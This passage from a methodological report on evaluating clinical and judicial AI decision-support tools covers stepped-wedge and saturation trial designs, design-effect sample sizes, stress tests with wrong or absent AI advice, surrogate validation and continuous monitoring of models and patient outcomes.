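Managers may refuse to join a trial in which half the clinics never get the AI tool. In a staggered rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, every institution starts without the tool and they all receive it in random order. A network of 16 clinics could introduce it at four more clinics each month.

Suppose the share of visits with a treatment error falls from 30% to 24% in the first four clinics when they switch, and from 32% to 29% in the twelve still waiting. The estimated effect, using the difference-in-differences method from the Virginia study, is the 6-point fall minus the 3-point fall, or a reduction of 3 percentage points. The waiting clinics are a fairer comparison group than the ineligible defendants in Virginia because the order of switching is random.

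The comparison ends when the last clinic switches, so the design is poor at detecting slow effects such as a loss of skill. More clinics use the AI as time passes, so the result depends on how well the analysis separates the AI's effect from other trends. If the developer updates the model halfway through, early clinics will have used both versions and late ones only the new version.

*Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospitals, describes a stepped-wedge trial of AI-written clinical notes. AI wrote 38% of the 71,487 notes in the study period, and clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of patient time. They also reported slightly less exhaustion, but any gain in professional fulfilment did not meet the threshold set in advance.

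Many organisations already introduce software in phases, which one researcher told Paskov and colleagues is a cheap and underused opportunity for experiments. These experiments work best if the order in which sites get the software is random. If the most enthusiastic clinics go first, for example, their enthusiasm rather than the software may explain any improvement.

### Varying the share of users

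Another design measures the spillovers directly. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) describes experiments that first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, then randomly choose those members. The results in the invented clinic network would be as follows.

| Clinicians with AI | Bad outcomes, non-users' patients | Bad outcomes, users' patients | Bad outcomes, whole clinic |
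|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 10 |
| Half | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
| All | – | 11 | 11 |

In the clinics where half the clinicians have the tool, patients whose clinician has it do better than patients whose clinician doesn't. But the second group does worse than patients in clinics where nobody has the tool, which shows the harm from the queues.

To test whether such a difference is real, Liu and Shaikh first assume there is no spillover, so a non-user's results would be the same whatever share of colleagues had the tool. Researchers can then reshuffle the shares in the data many times and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. A related test checks whether any spillover exceeds a limit set in advance, which would suit a clinic that can accept slightly longer waits.

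*Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists earlier uses of the design in studies of cash transfers, school vouchers and help with finding jobs. The share of people treated matters in job placement, for example, because a programme that gets one person hired may only have displaced another applicant. The design would also suit panels that share an AI adviser. A court could randomly vary whether none, one, two or all three members of a panel see the advice to learn how many should see it.

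### How many patients a trial really has

Patients of the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one provides less new information than a patient from elsewhere. The design effect measures how much this inflates the number of patients a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*k*

Here *m* is the number of patients in each cluster (a group that researchers assign together), and *k* is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the effective sample size. This is the effective-number formula for forecasters, applied to patients.

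The next table applies the formula to the 9,347 patients in the Penda analysis, assuming that *k* is 0.01.

| Unit of assignment | Number of units | Average patients per unit | Design effect | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9,347 | 1 | 1 | 9,347 |
| Clinician | 103 | 91 | 1.9 | about 4,900 |
| Clinic | 16 | 584 | 6.8 | about 1,400 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a *k* of about 0.006. At that value, the effective sample would be about 6,200 patients if the study assigned clinicians and 2,200 if it assigned clinics. The similarity within clinics may be lower still, because patients at the same clinic often see different clinicians. But the clinics ranged from 285 to 1,489 patients, and allowing for these unequal sizes lowers the figure of 1,400 to about 1,100.

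Recruiting more patients at the same clinics soon stops helping, because the effective sample size approaches a limit equal to the number of clinics divided by *k*. With 16 clinics and a *k* of 0.01, that limit is 1,600. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 20 to 17.5 per 1,000 patients, a plausible effect for Penda's tool, requires an effective sample size of about 89,000. A trial that assigned whole clinics would therefore need at least 890 of them.

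A staggered rollout can need fewer clinics because it partly compares each clinic with itself. Measuring a common outcome also reduces the number needed. Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49% of visits, roughly what physicians found in Penda's first study, takes only about 1,200 effective patients. Sixteen clinics might be just enough, though clinicians who work together may share habits that make *k* higher for errors than for recovery.

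### What to record together

Each of the earlier studies lacked a measure that would have helped explain its result. An institution could collect all of the following measures in one study.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Private judgments | Members record an answer before they see the AI or one another's answers |
| Error correlation between members | Several members judge the same sample of cases, and researchers later compare their errors |
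| Spread between members | The same sample shows how much a decision depends on who makes it |
| Quality of overrides | Researchers count how many overrides corrected the AI and how many introduced an error |
| Institutional outcome | Researchers follow everyone the institution serves, including people whose cases involved no AI |
| Reversals and appeals | Researchers record which decisions a higher body changed, and why |
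| Performance when the AI is wrong or absent | Members judge cases with known wrong advice, and some work periods have no AI |

Several of these measures rely on private judgments that members record before seeing any advice. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a member who agrees with the AI was persuaded by it or already held the same view. But writing down an answer first may change how people use advice, so members in both arms should do it. If the institution doesn't plan to keep the practice after the study, it could ask for first answers only on a random sample of cases.

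The sample of shared cases requires extra work in courts and clinics where one person normally handles each case. The spread can be calculated as soon as members have answered. The error correlation can be calculated only once the true outcomes are known, and some of those may be missing because of selective labels.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends recording the context of overrides as well as their frequency. The context could help show whether a clinician ignored an alert for a good reason or never read it.

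Reversals are the hardest measure to interpret. A fall in successful appeals could mean that decisions have improved, or that well-written AI rationales discourage people from appealing. If the appeal body uses the same AI, it may also repeat the original decision-maker's mistakes. Having independent reviewers work without the AI on a random sample of all decisions, whether or not anyone appealed, would avoid both problems.

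With this many measures, one may well improve by chance. *Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to name one primary outcome in advance and to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect.

### Stress tests with a wrong or absent AI

Average results mostly reflect the days when the AI works well. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test that measures how much of people's performance survives when the advice gets worse:

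preserved performance = 1 − average shortfall from the baseline

The shortfall in each period is the percentage by which performance is below its level before the change, or zero if it is not below. Liu applied the formula to an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI whose advice was right 80% of the time for 20 trials and 20% of the time for the next ten. People made good final choices in 69.6% of the last ten trials before the change, 20.8% of the first five after it and 32.8% of the last five. The two later figures are 30% and 47% of the level before the change, so preserved performance is their average, 38.5%. The quality of the moves people picked before seeing the advice did not clearly change, which suggests the bad advice caused the fall.

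The baseline here includes help from a good AI, so even someone who ignored the AI completely after the change might fall below it. An institution should also compare its performance under stress with its performance before it had any AI. If it does worse than it did then, the failing tool is doing harm.

Liu measures the effect of occasional wrong advice by comparing people's answers before and after they see it. In a study of art judgments, accuracy when the advice was wrong fell from 51% to 34%, and among people judging skin conditions it fell from 51% to 44%. In a trip-planning study, final accuracy on such cases ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions, but most of that difference already existed in people's first answers, so it isn't evidence of a large difference in resilience. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in that study by less than 2 points on average.

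A good result under stress can also come from ignoring the AI altogether. In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance under both conditions, along with the task, the baseline, the type of failure, how long it lasted and how people used the advice.

Liu extends the framework to teams and organisations but tested only individuals. For a team, the protected performance could be the quality of its joint decisions. For an organisation, it could be whether a service that depends on AI keeps running. Liu warns against simply averaging individual scores, because a shared model can mislead many people at once.

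A rough calculation with the art figures shows how much this matters. Suppose three people who each perform like the average participant vote independently on equally difficult two-option cases. Wrong advice lowers each member's accuracy by 17 points, to about two thirds of its original level, but lowers the majority's accuracy by 25 points, from 52% to 27%, or about half. A panel whose members discuss their reasons or call in an outside expert might do better, and a team stress test should measure whether it does.

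A clinic can test how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice by using old cases with known answers and mixing wrong recommendations among right ones, since it can't deliberately give wrong advice about real patients. It can test how clinicians perform without AI during normal work by switching the tool off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the results with those from before it introduced the tool. The Polish colonoscopy study made a similar comparison without random assignment.

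### Whether such trials are worth the cost

In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials are a poor fit for clinical AI. Trials often take several years, and by the end the model may be out of date or medicine may have changed. In 2016, for example, new international guidelines redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

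An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that human studies can't always keep up with frequently updated models. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a journal reviewer can ask for a benchmark to be rerun on a newer model, but rerunning a human study means recruiting new people. Many existing trials are also small. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes a review of 39 trials of AI-assisted tools, in which 59% of the trials took place at a single centre and 18% had too few participants to detect the effect under study.

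People who will work without AI are also becoming harder to find. *Cyborg evals*, a proposal for new kinds of experiment, quotes a February 2026 report by the research group METR in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The proposal suggests comparing people who use the newest model with people who use the previous one. This comparison could help an institution decide whether to upgrade, but it wouldn't show whether the institution was right to adopt AI.

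Defenders of trials reply that only a trial can establish whether a tool helps. *Principles and Guidelines* calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available, because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* says that observational data can't definitively establish clinical usefulness.

They can also point out that few studies have shown that better performance leads to better outcomes. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* found several studies in which AI made clinicians more confident or consistent, but only one in which this led to fewer unnecessary biopsies or excisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that measured patients' health outcomes, although several had enrolled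 thousands of patients. These reviews mostly show that researchers haven't measured outcomes. The Penda trial and the Virginia study are stronger evidence for the defenders because they did measure outcomes and found no clear improvement.

The critics are right about rare outcomes in small networks, where even a perfectly run trial would have too few institutions. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend their trial after simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The critics' argument about speed is weaker. Enrolment in the Penda trial took 12 weeks, and the results appeared about 11 months after it ended. Faster analysis and publication could have saved more time than a smaller trial.

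A trial can also remain useful after the model changes. Paskov and colleagues note that if an update reaches every user at the same time, the comparison between arms can stay valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system instead of a fixed model. A changing system is closer to what an institution buys when it subscribes to a tool. Findings about people, such as how often clinicians act on alerts, may also stay relevant longer than findings about a particular model's accuracy.

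### What would validate a surrogate

A surrogate measure is one that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because they can observe it sooner or more often. Even surrogates can take a long time to collect. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring AI in radiology, notes that the interval cancer rate may take years.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that trials treat process measures, such as the time until a clinician acts, and outcomes equally as main results. This would show sooner whether a tool fits into daily work. But a tool could then succeed on the process measures without helping any patient, as might have happened in Kenya with better notes.

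*Development and standardisation of 'time-in-range' measurement for clinical endpoints in retinal diseases* says that researchers should confirm the link between a surrogate and the real benefit, usually by following patients over time. For decision support, such a link among patients is not enough, because careful clinicians may both write full notes and treat patients well. Patients with fuller notes would then tend to recover more often, but a tool that writes the notes for everyone could break that link.

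A stronger test would compare effects across many randomised trials or institutions:

effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on surrogate

If note ratings were a good surrogate, the tools that improved them most would also improve recovery most, and the results would lie close to the line. The constant *a* would be near zero, because a tool with no effect on ratings would have no effect on recovery. The line would also correctly predict the results of trials not used to draw it.

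Validating a surrogate takes the same large trials that surrogates are supposed to replace, but a validated surrogate could then be used to evaluate many later tools. The validation may not carry over to a very different kind of tool. For example, patients of doctors who find more adenomas later develop fewer cancers, but software that mainly finds additional tiny, harmless growths could raise the detection rate without preventing any cancer.

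Users' satisfaction would probably fail such a test. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a five-week trial run in which clinicians used AI drafts for 20% of their replies to messages. They reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, but spent no less time reading and replying.

### Continuous monitoring

Fosset and colleagues propose monitoring continuously and running formal trials when the results warrant them. One part of the monitoring tracks the model, including its accuracy, its false alarms and whether it works equally well for different groups. Another tracks what happens to patients. Both are necessary because a model can stay accurate while clinicians stop acting on its alerts.

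If monitoring finds that the model's probabilities have become slightly less accurate, within limits set in advance and with no sign of harm, the institution continues monitoring. If performance falls in a way that might affect patients, the institution pauses the tool for the affected group, corrects the model, and runs a new trial, such as a staggered rollout that measures both the model's accuracy and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, the institution switches the tool off until a full trial shows that it works. Fosset and colleagues still want trials before the first use of new or high-risk tools. They wrote the framework for models that predict risks, and consider it necessary but not sufficient for language models.

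Monitoring alone has no comparison group. If fewer patients return with unresolved symptoms this year, the AI may have helped, or there may have been less illness. An institution could keep a comparison group by withholding the tool from a small random share of cases. This would cost more than ordinary monitoring but much less than a separate trial.

If Penda withheld the tool from 5% of its roughly 400,000 visits a year, it would have about a 70% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 20 to 17.5 per 1,000 within a year. Penda would need to learn the outcome of every visit, perhaps from its own records, since telephoning every patient would be expensive. Like any trial that assigns individual cases, this comparison would miss the tool's effects on clinicians' learning and on queues. Switching the tool off in whole clinics for randomly chosen weeks would measure the effect on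 queues, but a week is too short for clinicians to lose the habits they have learned from the tool.
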